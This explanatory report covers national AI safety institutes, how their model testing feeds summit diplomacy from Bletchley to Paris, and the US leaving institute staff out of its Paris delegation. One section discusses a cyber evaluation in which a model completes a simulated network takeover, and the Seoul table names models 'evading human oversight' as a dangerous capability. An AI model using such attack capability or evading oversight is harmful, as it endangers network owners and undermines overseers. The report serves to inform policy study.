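# National AI safety institutes in international AI diplomacy, and what changes when their staff are left out of summit delegations

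## What AI safety institutes do and how their work reaches negotiators

AI safety institutes are government bodies, or offices with a government mandate, that test advanced AI systems and research their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments have since followed. Their staff are mostly scientists and engineers. Since 2023, governments have met at international AI summits, where they agree on statements about what the technology can do and how states should respond. The institutes hold much of governments' first-hand knowledge of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

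A state's delegation, the people it formally sends to speak and negotiate for it, may or may not include institute staff. The choice drew public attention in February 2025, when Reuters reported that the United States had dropped its institute's staff from the delegation to the AI summit in Paris. How much the choice matters depends on what the institutes do and how their test findings make their way into negotiated text.

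### Testing without regulating

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the features shared by the British, American and Japanese institutes. All were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They did research, helped to develop standards, and cooperated with industry and other governments. Safety evaluations were central to all of this work.

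An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, with a stated method and score. In a "capture-the-flag" test, testers hide a piece of text in a computer system, tell the model to break in and retrieve it, and count how often it succeeds. The score depends on both the model and elicitation, which means getting the model to perform its best through prompts, tools, settings and repeated attempts. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, so a low score means little without knowing how thoroughly the testers tried to elicit the model's best performance.

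Few governments could do this work before 2023. The UK institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI later said that the department employed one AI researcher when the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in Whitehall in June 2023. By the time AISI published *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it had a team of two dozen researchers.

The institutes are not regulators. Ministers set up the British and American institutes inside existing departments, without a statute that would let them compel companies to act, and they can test unreleased models because developers agree to it. According to techUK (2024), the trade association of the British technology industry, the UK institute does not label systems "safe" or "unsafe", its results serve as early warnings, and the developer decides whether to release. This arrangement gives governments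 access quickly, but critics whom Araujo and colleagues cite worry that such closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality.

The exception is the European Union's AI Office, which tests models and takes part in meetings of institutes but also enforces the EU's AI Act (Centre for Future Generations, *The AI Safety Institute Network*). Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* also describes it as the only such body with regulatory authority. The AI Office can therefore act on a test result that its officials discuss with foreign colleagues, whereas its British and American counterparts can only report the result to someone else.

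### The main institutes and their names

| Institute | Founded | Parent body | Name changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Foundation Model Taskforce (April 2023), Frontier AI Taskforce (September 2023), AI Safety Institute (November 2023), AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| United States: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | November 2023 (announced) | Department of Commerce, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | AI Safety Institute (2023), Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025), CAISSI (2026) |
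| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | None |
| European Union: AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | None |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | May 2024 (designated) | Backed by the Infocomm Media Development Authority | An existing centre that took on the role of institute |

Canada, France, South Korea, Australia and Kenya have also set up or announced institutes or similar offices.

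Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, that the UK institute would replace "safety" with "security" in its name. He said in the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change". In the same release, the government promised a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) argued that the new name better described priorities the team had always had. He still included the risk of harm from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them, though the word "security" might seem to exclude it. On his account, the government had changed the label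 and added some tasks. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the tasks he listed (chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud) fit the claim.

In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, issued in June 2025, Lutnick complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." However, the statement also said that the renamed AI Safety Institute would make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assess foreign as well as American systems. *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, a report in the federal technology publication FedScoop, judged the institute's primary role "more or less the same".

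The duties Lutnick gave the institute in June 2025 include representing US interests internationally and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A lack of mandate to work abroad therefore cannot explain the absence of its staff from any summit since then. This does not apply to the Paris summit, which took place four months earlier.

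The institute's 2026 name followed an order, signed by President Trump on 29 September 2026 and announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the language of the federal government. The order's full text, published in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not mention the institute. The duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The two American renamings reflect how the administration wants to talk about the technology more than what the testers do.

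### How a summit produces a text

An AI summit usually ends with a non-binding declaration of a few pages. The host government circulates a draft beforehand, officials in other capitals send back objections and alternative wording, and leaders or ministers endorse a largely finished text at the summit. These meetings form the political track. Specialists meet on a parallel technical track to agree on methods and exchange results, often in side meetings and often among fewer states.

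At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including China, signed the declaration, while 11 countries and the leading AI companies agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a statement on AI safety science. It set no specific goals or mechanisms for cooperation between institutes, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Technical staff took up the details six months later in San Francisco, where ten members launched the international network of institutes (the Network, from here on).

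Delegation lists do not record who read the drafts before a summit, so they are an incomplete guide to who influenced the text. Officials settle most of the wording in advance, and a specialist who joins the delegation only for the summit can work only on the few phrases still in dispute and whatever the side meetings take up. A specialist who read every draft in the preceding months but stayed home during the summit may have had more influence.

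### Four routes from a test to a text

Supplying test results is the institutes' simplest contribution and the one that least requires staff to travel. Kyle (2025), in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, described the UK institute's purpose as building a scientific basis of evidence that helps policymakers keep the country safe. His statement to Parliament added that Britain would share the research with allies. According to AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, the institute also wants to use what it learns from tests to build an international approach to defining and measuring risks. Any negotiator can read a published result, but techUK explained that the UK institute publishes only selected portions of its findings and keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. A foreign delegation may therefore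 have little more than the headline number, in which case it helps to have someone in the room who knows how the testers got it.

Institute staff can also check draft language. The Bletchley Declaration identified particular risks from models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This phrase is adequate for a diplomat, but a tester would ask which capabilities it covers, what test measures them, and whether "today" means the day of signing or the day of reading. A model that met the description in November 2023 would be unremarkable now. Governments seldom publish their drafts, so the public record rarely shows whether a specialist caught such a problem. Checking is therefore the hardest contribution to trace. Its loss may also damage a text the most, because a badly defined term looks the same on the page as a well-defined one.

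Institutes also brief ministers at home, and this depends on how close they are to the people who decide. The UK institute belongs to the department whose secretary of state speaks for Britain on AI. The US institute is further from decision-makers. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by the news site The Information in October 2026, describes a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where an official complained of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. If that account is right, the administration thought its testers were too far from its decisions. Regular contact with the minister's office can give an institute year-round the access that a seat on a delegation gives it for a few days.

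The last contribution, agreeing on methods with foreign counterparts, is the one institutes cannot easily leave to diplomats. If two countries test the same model in different ways and get different scores, their negotiators will argue about the risk when they actually disagree about the test. In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called its members "technical organisations" and gave them, among other tasks, shared approaches to interpreting tests and joint testing exercises, in which several institutes test the same models and compare methods and results. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, adds staff exchanges and the more ambitious possibility of mutual recognition, under which a test done in one country would count in the others, so developers would not have to repeat it.

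This work has advanced most outside the summits. In December 2025 the US institute hosted Network members and company representatives in San Diego, alongside the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS, to compare practices for automated evaluations. NIST published the members' preliminary consensus the following February in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), noting that discussions would continue at that month's summit in India. It also wrote that the US institute would use the talks to advocate for American interests. So even the technical track is partly political, and a specialist who goes abroad to discuss measurement may also have political instructions.

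### A worked example: three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026 the UK institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, on a simulated attack against a corporate network. The exercise has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the result: the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. (The seven failures must therefore have averaged about 18 steps each, more than half of the way.)

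A negotiator who wants a declaration to call for special precautions around "a model able to complete such an attack" would need to know whether Mythos Preview qualifies.

Three successes in ten attempts is 30%, but with so few attempts the true success rate could be well away from that figure. The standard way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval, the range of true rates compatible with the result. A model with a true rate of 6.7% would succeed three or more times in ten attempts only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65.2% would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. Rates outside those limits fit the result badly, so the interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The result is therefore compatible with a model that fails more than nine times in ten and with one that succeeds about two times in three. The institute would need about 80 attempts to narrow the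 interval to roughly ten percentage points either side of the estimate.

It is also unclear how often a model must succeed to count as "able". An attacker who can try again does not need a high success rate. If the true rate is 30%, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, so the chance of at least one success is about 97%. At 7%, the bottom of the interval, that chance is still about even. On this evidence, Mythos Preview is able if the word means succeeding at least once in ten tries. The observed 30% falls short of succeeding at least half the time, but the test doesn't rule out that the model meets this standard too, because a model with a true rate of 50% would score three or fewer out of ten about 17% of the time.

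The 97% figure also assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. That might not hold in a real attack, because a company that notices the first intrusion may block later ones. AISI stated that its test networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and that the testers had directed it to attack and given it access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The statistical interval reflects only chance variation on one simulated network, so more attempts there would not show how the model performs on a different one.

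The count also depends on elicitation. Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still rising at that limit, so a larger budget might have raised the count. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The interval for 6 in 10 is roughly 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier one, so those counts alone do not prove that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better. A stronger sign is that the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which the earlier version had never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

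Before a phrase about a model's ability to take over networks goes into a text, the negotiator has to ask how often the model must succeed and in how many attempts, what kind of network it faces and how well defended, how much computation and human help it gets, and which version was tested. A usable clause might refer to a model that takes over a small undefended network at least once in ten attempts, starting with access to the network and using no more than 100 million tokens per attempt. Few leaders would want to read such a clumsy clause aloud. A declaration could leave the detail to an annex or to the institutes, provided that somebody who understands the test has told the drafters what the short phrase leaves out.

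## Bletchley, Seoul and San Francisco, 2023–2024: the summits that built a network of institutes

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. No AI safety institute was operating yet. Political leaders announced the first institutes at that summit and agreed to link them at the next one, in Seoul. A year after Bletchley, specialists from nine countries and the European Union met in San Francisco as a network of institutes. British institute staff were soon helping to prepare the summits.

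### Bletchley: a declaration and a testing agreement

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) does not mention safety institutes. In it, governments put most of the burden of testing on the developers of unusually powerful AI systems, who have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe. The governments' own agenda included evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and "relevant public sector capability", but nothing in the declaration commits them to test anything. They also resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research", a phrase that describes cooperation among researchers in general.

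A smaller group went further on the second day. Leaders from ten countries and the European Union met the main AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release. They planned to share the results, where safe, with other countries where the models would be used, and to work towards common testing methods. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. China had joined the declaration the day before but took no part in this agreement.

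Britain launched an AI safety institute as a contribution to the testing agreement, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American one in a speech at the US Embassy in London on 1 November, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*. Their role was still unsettled. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's eight roundtables. Participants in the roundtable on company practice wanted the institutes to act as trusted outsiders and supply standardised benchmarks. Those in the roundtable on national policy concluded that "further consideration is needed to understand what work such institutes will take on".

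The technical staff at Bletchley came from the Frontier AI Taskforce, the team that became the UK institute. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the Taskforce in the opening plenary, after the technology secretary and the leading AI nations. The roundtable chairs all came from outside the Taskforce. They were three ministers, the British government's chief scientific adviser and four people from research and non-profit organisations. The Taskforce's recorded role was to present evidence to the people who would hold the discussions.

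The Taskforce opened the Bletchley summit with demonstrations of what AI models could do, and the government had just published a paper on AI risks that included previously classified information. In *Third progress report*, Hogarth (2024) credited this effort with getting nine companies to agree to government testing and with leading the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to make the Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The demonstrations cannot have led to the institute, because Sunak had announced it in a speech on 26 October, before the summit. They may have helped persuade the companies, although several had published their own safety policies the week before. Hogarth chaired the Taskforce and had reason to rate its influence highly.

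### The International AI Safety Report

Every country at Bletchley also welcomed a plan for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. Britain's technology department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the writing group, which consists mainly of academics. An advisory panel from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations oversaw the first version, according to the UK government (2024). The UK institute provides the secretariat that runs the project, so its staff have a continuing role in the report, though not as its authors.

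The UK institute later shared that work with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a short supplement issued in November 2025, lists a secretariat of eight people from the UK institute and five from Mila.

The report's timing follows the summits. The interim version appeared on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. The Seoul programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) had ministers draw on the report when they discussed emerging risks and ways to reduce them. A minister could therefore cite a finding about, say, AI and cyber-attacks without bringing the scientists who had assessed the evidence.

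A delegation would also find it harder to dismiss such a finding as a rival's claim, because many governments had nominated members of the panel. According to AISI, the model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Like that body's assessments, the report identifies points on which scientists disagree. This also helps drafters, because another delegation can easily attack a sentence that treats a contested finding as settled.

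The report is less useful once drafting starts, because delegates can't use a document finished weeks earlier to work out what a phrase proposed that morning would cover. They can get evidence from it instead of from an institute's staff, but somebody still has to check the wording.

### Seoul: what politicians agreed and what they left to specialists

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with leaders meeting by video on the first day and ministers in person on the second. The leaders' declaration, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), supports efforts to create or expand safety institutes and build networks between them. Attached to it is the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which deals with the institutes' work. The statement's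 signatories were the ten countries and the EU that had made the testing agreement at Bletchley.

The ministers' statement the next day had wider support, from 27 countries and the EU, according to *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) by KEI, a Washington institute that studies Korean affairs. Sixteen companies also signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including the Chinese company Zhipu. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

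In each of these agreements, the signatories set a general aim and left the details to specialists. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* describes what the ministers agreed about dangerous capabilities, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* describes the companies' promises.

| Subject | Agreed in Seoul | Left to specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation between institutes | Leaders had a "shared ambition" to develop an international network | Which joint work to do. The leaders listed only steps that it "may include", such as sharing information about models and monitoring incidents |
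| Testing methods | Leaders wanted methods that work together across countries | The tests, data sets and scoring criteria |
| Dangerous capabilities | Ministers agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without safeguards, including some related to chemical and biological weapons and to evading human oversight | The threshold for each capability |
| Company risk management | Companies promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce | How to measure the risks and what counts as "sufficiently", which fell mostly to the companies' own staff |

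The thresholds are the hardest of these to hand over. Suppose ministers want safeguards on any model that substantially helps someone make a chemical weapon. Testers can measure how much a model helps by running what Ilott and Leung call a human uplift study. It resembles a randomised trial and measures how much AI improves the performance of people such as novices on a task. If 5% of novices complete a harmless stand-in task without the model and 15% complete it with the model, the uplift is ten percentage points. Testers cannot determine by experiment whether ten points is too much, because that depends on how much risk a government will accept in return for the model's benefits.

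Specialists did not agree on who should set risk thresholds. Ilott and Leung, the UK institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote that it was working with industry, academics and other governments to "flesh out specific thresholds". Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, thought the acceptable level of risk was a question of values more than of evidence, and advised the Network not to address it. The two positions are compatible if testers propose thresholds and explain what each would permit, and ministers then choose. But that requires ministers and testers to meet again to discuss the same text. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the decision on thresholds would be made in France, which gave delegations to the Paris summit a practical reason to bring someone who understood the measurements.

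The companies had the same deadline for publishing their safety frameworks, documents that explain which precautions a company will take as its models become more capable. By November 2024, Adan and colleagues knew of only three that had done so: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The number of institute staff who took part in Seoul is difficult to establish. The UK government's official attendee lists for Bletchley (*AI Safety Summit*, 2023) and Seoul (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024) name governments and organisations but no individuals. The Seoul programme had participants "present the work of national AI Safety Institutes" to the ministers but did not specify who would present. In the UK institute's own reports, Hogarth wrote in February 2024 that its staff had already been to Seoul twice that year to prepare the summit with the South Korean government, and AISI wrote in May that its team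 was attending.

The two preparatory trips may have mattered more than attending the summit, because officials settle much of a summit text in advance. Less is on record about the US institute. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, released the institute's strategy on the first day of the summit and announced plans for a meeting of institutes in San Francisco, but the official list names only countries, so it does not show whether any of the institute's staff were in Seoul. Seoul is therefore a poor baseline for judging the American delegation to Paris nine months later.

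### San Francisco: the institutes meet as a network

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the Network's first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024. The American National Standards Institute's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States took the first chair. Technical experts came from every member's institute or nearest equivalent, and an Associated Press photograph in the Clarke County Tribune shows Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's director, at the meeting. The specialists were the main participants, although a foreign ministry was one of the hosts.

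The members chose three subjects to work on first: the risks of synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio and video), the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models that many other systems are built on), and risk assessment for advanced AI. Their mission statement listed four broader areas of cooperation: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at different stages of AI development. In a joint statement on risk assessment, they agreed that assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative and reproducible, and involve a range of stakeholders.

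Reproducibility is the hardest principle for testers to meet, because a second institute needs access to the same version of the model and to the first institute's full method, part of which may be confidential. The members had thus agreed to a principle they would sometimes break. Their later joint testing exercises were partly meant to find out how far different institutes could get the same results.

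Governments and other organisations committed a modest sum to research, just over $11 million, including $3.8 million from the United States through its aid agency, USAID, for work in partner countries. By comparison, Britain and its partners had announced £80 million at Bletchley for AI projects in developing countries. The Network's main resource was its members' staff time, which was scarce. An institute that sends its best people to every meeting has fewer of them left to test models, and CSIS pointed out that the G7, the United Nations, the OECD and several other bodies were all drawing on the same small community of officials with real expertise in AI safety.

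CSIS also gave a commercial reason for the United States to attend. The EU's AI Office had until May 2025 to prepare codes of practice for developers of the most powerful models, and it might use the Network's work. Almost all of those developers were American, so American testers in the Network could influence rules that would bind their own country's companies in Europe. Even a government with little interest in AI safety might want its specialists to attend for that reason.

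### Doubts about membership, China and company influence

The Network began without a procedure for deciding who could join. Germany and Italy had signed the Statement of Intent in Seoul but took part only through the EU, while Kenya, which had not signed it, was a founding member. CSIS traced the final list to an announcement in September 2024 by Raimondo and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state. Nine of the ten members had been part of the testing agreement on the second day of Bletchley, so politicians had largely determined the membership of this technical body a year before its specialists first met.

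Adan and colleagues saw good reasons to admit more countries, since unsafe AI could harm any country and more members would bring money, legitimacy and a better chance of consistent standards. But they also recognised that new members might have less expertise or weaker cybersecurity and could slow the most advanced work. They proposed three tiers. Core members, with established institutes, would vote and have full access to shared resources. Associates would join working groups and see selected material. Observers, such as companies and universities, would contribute to particular projects.

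Other governments were willing to discuss AI risks with China but did not include it when they began to cooperate on tests. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, China was invited only to the ministers' meeting at both summits. It joined the Bletchley Declaration and is on the list of participants for Seoul, but it is not among the countries named at the head of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), as reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database. It was not part of the Bletchley testing agreement, the Statement of Intent or the Network.

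The argument against including China is that testers hold sensitive information. Adan and colleagues noted that institutes might want to withhold details of a model's design, or their elicitation techniques, in case a rival used them to build stronger systems. Some evaluation results, such as how well a model can help with a cyber-attack, also bear on national security. But the same paper lists information that is much safer to share: how a country set up its institute, which models to test and for what, and what counts as an AI incident. Tiered membership could separate the two kinds of information. Adan and colleagues suggested admitting particular Chinese researchers, university centres or technical organisations as associates or observers, without giving the Chinese government a vote.

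That was a reasonable compromise, though it would not have given the Network a counterpart with access to whatever the Chinese government knows about Chinese models. The International AI Safety Report already provided more limited contact. Its November 2025 update lists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, among its contributors.

Concern about the role of companies began with the Bletchley guest list. *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), from the British technology news site UKTN, counted 40 industry and related organisations at the summit, 20 of them headquartered in the United States. The concern applied more directly to the institutes, because they depended on the companies for access to unreleased models. Adan and colleagues warned that letting companies join the Network could lead to real or perceived capture, and proposed limiting them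 to observer status in specific working groups. In reply to the more general criticism, CSIS said that institutes, unlike the companies' own safety teams, have no financial interest in a test's outcome.

The reply is right about money but doesn't address access. Adan and colleagues pointed out that a company might be less willing to let an institute test its model if it knew the results would go to other governments. Even a wholly impartial institute would then have a reason to share less with its foreign counterparts. Companies also wanted the US institute to survive. According to CSIS, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that urged Congress in October 2024 to give it a basis in law. They may have found its tests useful, preferred a voluntary tester to a regulator, or quite possibly both.

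New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) raised a different objection on the day the San Francisco meeting opened. The Washington think tank argued that technical experts could not achieve international cooperation by themselves and that civil society, academics and business leaders needed to be involved. Its loose model was the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 when 22 scientists from ten countries met to discuss how to limit nuclear risks. This argument supports adding people to the technical track, but not removing the specialists. New America's more immediate concern was whether the administration of Donald Trump, who had won the American presidential election two weeks earlier, would want any part in the Network.

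## Paris, February 2025: a US delegation without institute staff

Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the AI summit in Paris. The US institute chaired the Network at the time, and ministers in Seoul had put off the question of risk thresholds until the French summit. By the time Trump's administration chose a delegation, the French hosts had shifted the summit's focus to other subjects and finished most of the joint statement.

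### From safety to investment

France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit. Before it opened, Tech Policy Press's *From Safety to Action* reported that the change worried people who work on AI safety. President Emmanuel Macron wanted a larger and more optimistic event that would bring money to France. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, and that Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure on the eve of the opening. According to Torchio (2025) in *The Paris Summit*, trust in AI was one of the programme's five themes, alongside global governance, the future of work, AI in the public interest, and innovation and culture.

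The institutes' work fell under the summit's "Trust in AI" track, which covered the Network, the International AI Safety Report and the companies' commitments from Seoul, according to *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. France gave AI safety less room at the summit while it was setting up an institute of its own, INESIA. Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, says INESIA was meant to bring together national bodies already working in the field.

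### The draft statement of 30 January

Transformer published a complete draft of the summit statement, dated 30 January, in *Leaked*. In the draft's three-sentence paragraph on safety, the signatories agree that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They also promise to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. The draft does not mention dangerous capabilities, risk thresholds, government testing or the institutes.

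An earlier version of the declaration was stronger. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, quotes its promise of "clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments and reports that the declaration also lost its mention of the Network's work. The text of 30 January contains neither, so the drafters had probably made both cuts by then.

Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK institute, told Transformer that the draft had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. A tester inside a delegation might have made the same criticism. The hosts had time to respond, but the safety paragraph in the final statement is word for word the same as in the draft.

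Governments were also approving the text before anyone travelled. The EU's member states held a written vote on 5 and 6 February, with every delegation in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The version that the Council circulated on 7 February, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), differs substantively from the final one only in its sentence about other international work on AI governance and in a footnote, absent from the final text, that limits the statement to civil uses of AI. Diplomats could evidently still make changes in the last few days, but they did not change the paragraph on safety.

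### The Reuters report of 6 February

On the day the EU vote closed, Reuters reported in *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation won't include AI Safety Institute staff* that the American delegation would have no technical staff from the institute. Reuters cited three unnamed people, two close to Washington's plans for the summit and a third who had been briefed on the matter. The first two also said the administration had cancelled trips by officials from the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department, which houses the institute.

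The administration had confirmed only some of the delegation. Vice President JD Vance would lead it, and a spokesperson for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said that Lynne Parker, its principal deputy director, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser on AI, would attend. The institute and the two departments did not comment before publication, and no one had confirmed on the record who was staying behind.

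The sources also cautioned that the absence probably reflected a Commerce Department still in transition after the inauguration. Trump had revoked a separate Biden-era executive order on AI, the institute had no director, and the administration's plans for it were unclear. The sources expected the Network to have a presence in Paris and said that American delegates could join its discussions. A shorter version of the story, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), omits all of this context, so anyone who read only that version could more easily have concluded that the White House had singled out its safety testers.

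Accounts from the summit are consistent with the report but do not prove it. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li recalls hearing Parker speak at the American embassy about America's opportunity in AI. Sorbonne University's *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks* (2025) announces an official side event on the role of AI safety institutes. It lists the UK institute and, subject to change, INESIA and the EU's AI Office, but no American body. The cancellation is plausible, and the visible American presence came from the White House, but someone from the US institute could still have been in Paris in another role.

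### Two days in Paris

Safety had a small place in the main programme. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote that the organisers left out any follow-up on the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described participants presenting safety frameworks and new security threats at sessions they had hurriedly arranged in hotels around the city. Discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room.

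At an event on 9 February, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, told Bengio that the report was "very, very long" and that she had managed only the first 100 of the 400 pages in Chinese, according to Hersey. A delegate who has no time to read the report still needs a specialist.

Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on the morning of 11 February, by the timing in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). According to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He mainly argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also complained that EU rules on online content and privacy burden smaller companies with compliance costs (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).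 He wanted AI to be free of ideological bias and warned against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states, an apparent reference to China. He left before Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke.

Vance did warn of one kind of danger, saying that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities, and he promised that the administration would block such efforts (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). The US institute could have helped with this part of his case. Only four months later, the commerce secretary told it to assess foreign AI systems. Vance's speech was hostile to safety as a reason for regulation, but it was compatible with much of the institute's testing.

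### Two refusals for different reasons

According to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed. The signatories included China, India and eight of the Network's ten members. The United States and the United Kingdom, the two members that had announced the first institutes, refused.

The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS wrote that the United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that Washington had insisted on no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Torchio lists the same three objections without citing a source, so both accounts may rest on the Times report.

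If the Times was right, the Americans got little of what they wanted. The final statement mentions both the environment and the United Nations. It doesn't mention existential risk, but neither did the draft of 30 January. American officials might have had it removed earlier, in the administration's first ten days, though none of these accounts gives evidence that they did. Most of the reported objections were political, and a specialist in testing models would have had little to contribute on whether the statement should refer to the United Nations.

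Britain explained its refusal to sign more fully. Its government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. A spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the text, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*, and Britain signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following the American lead, with a spokesperson saying "This isn't about the US," according to BusinessCloud.

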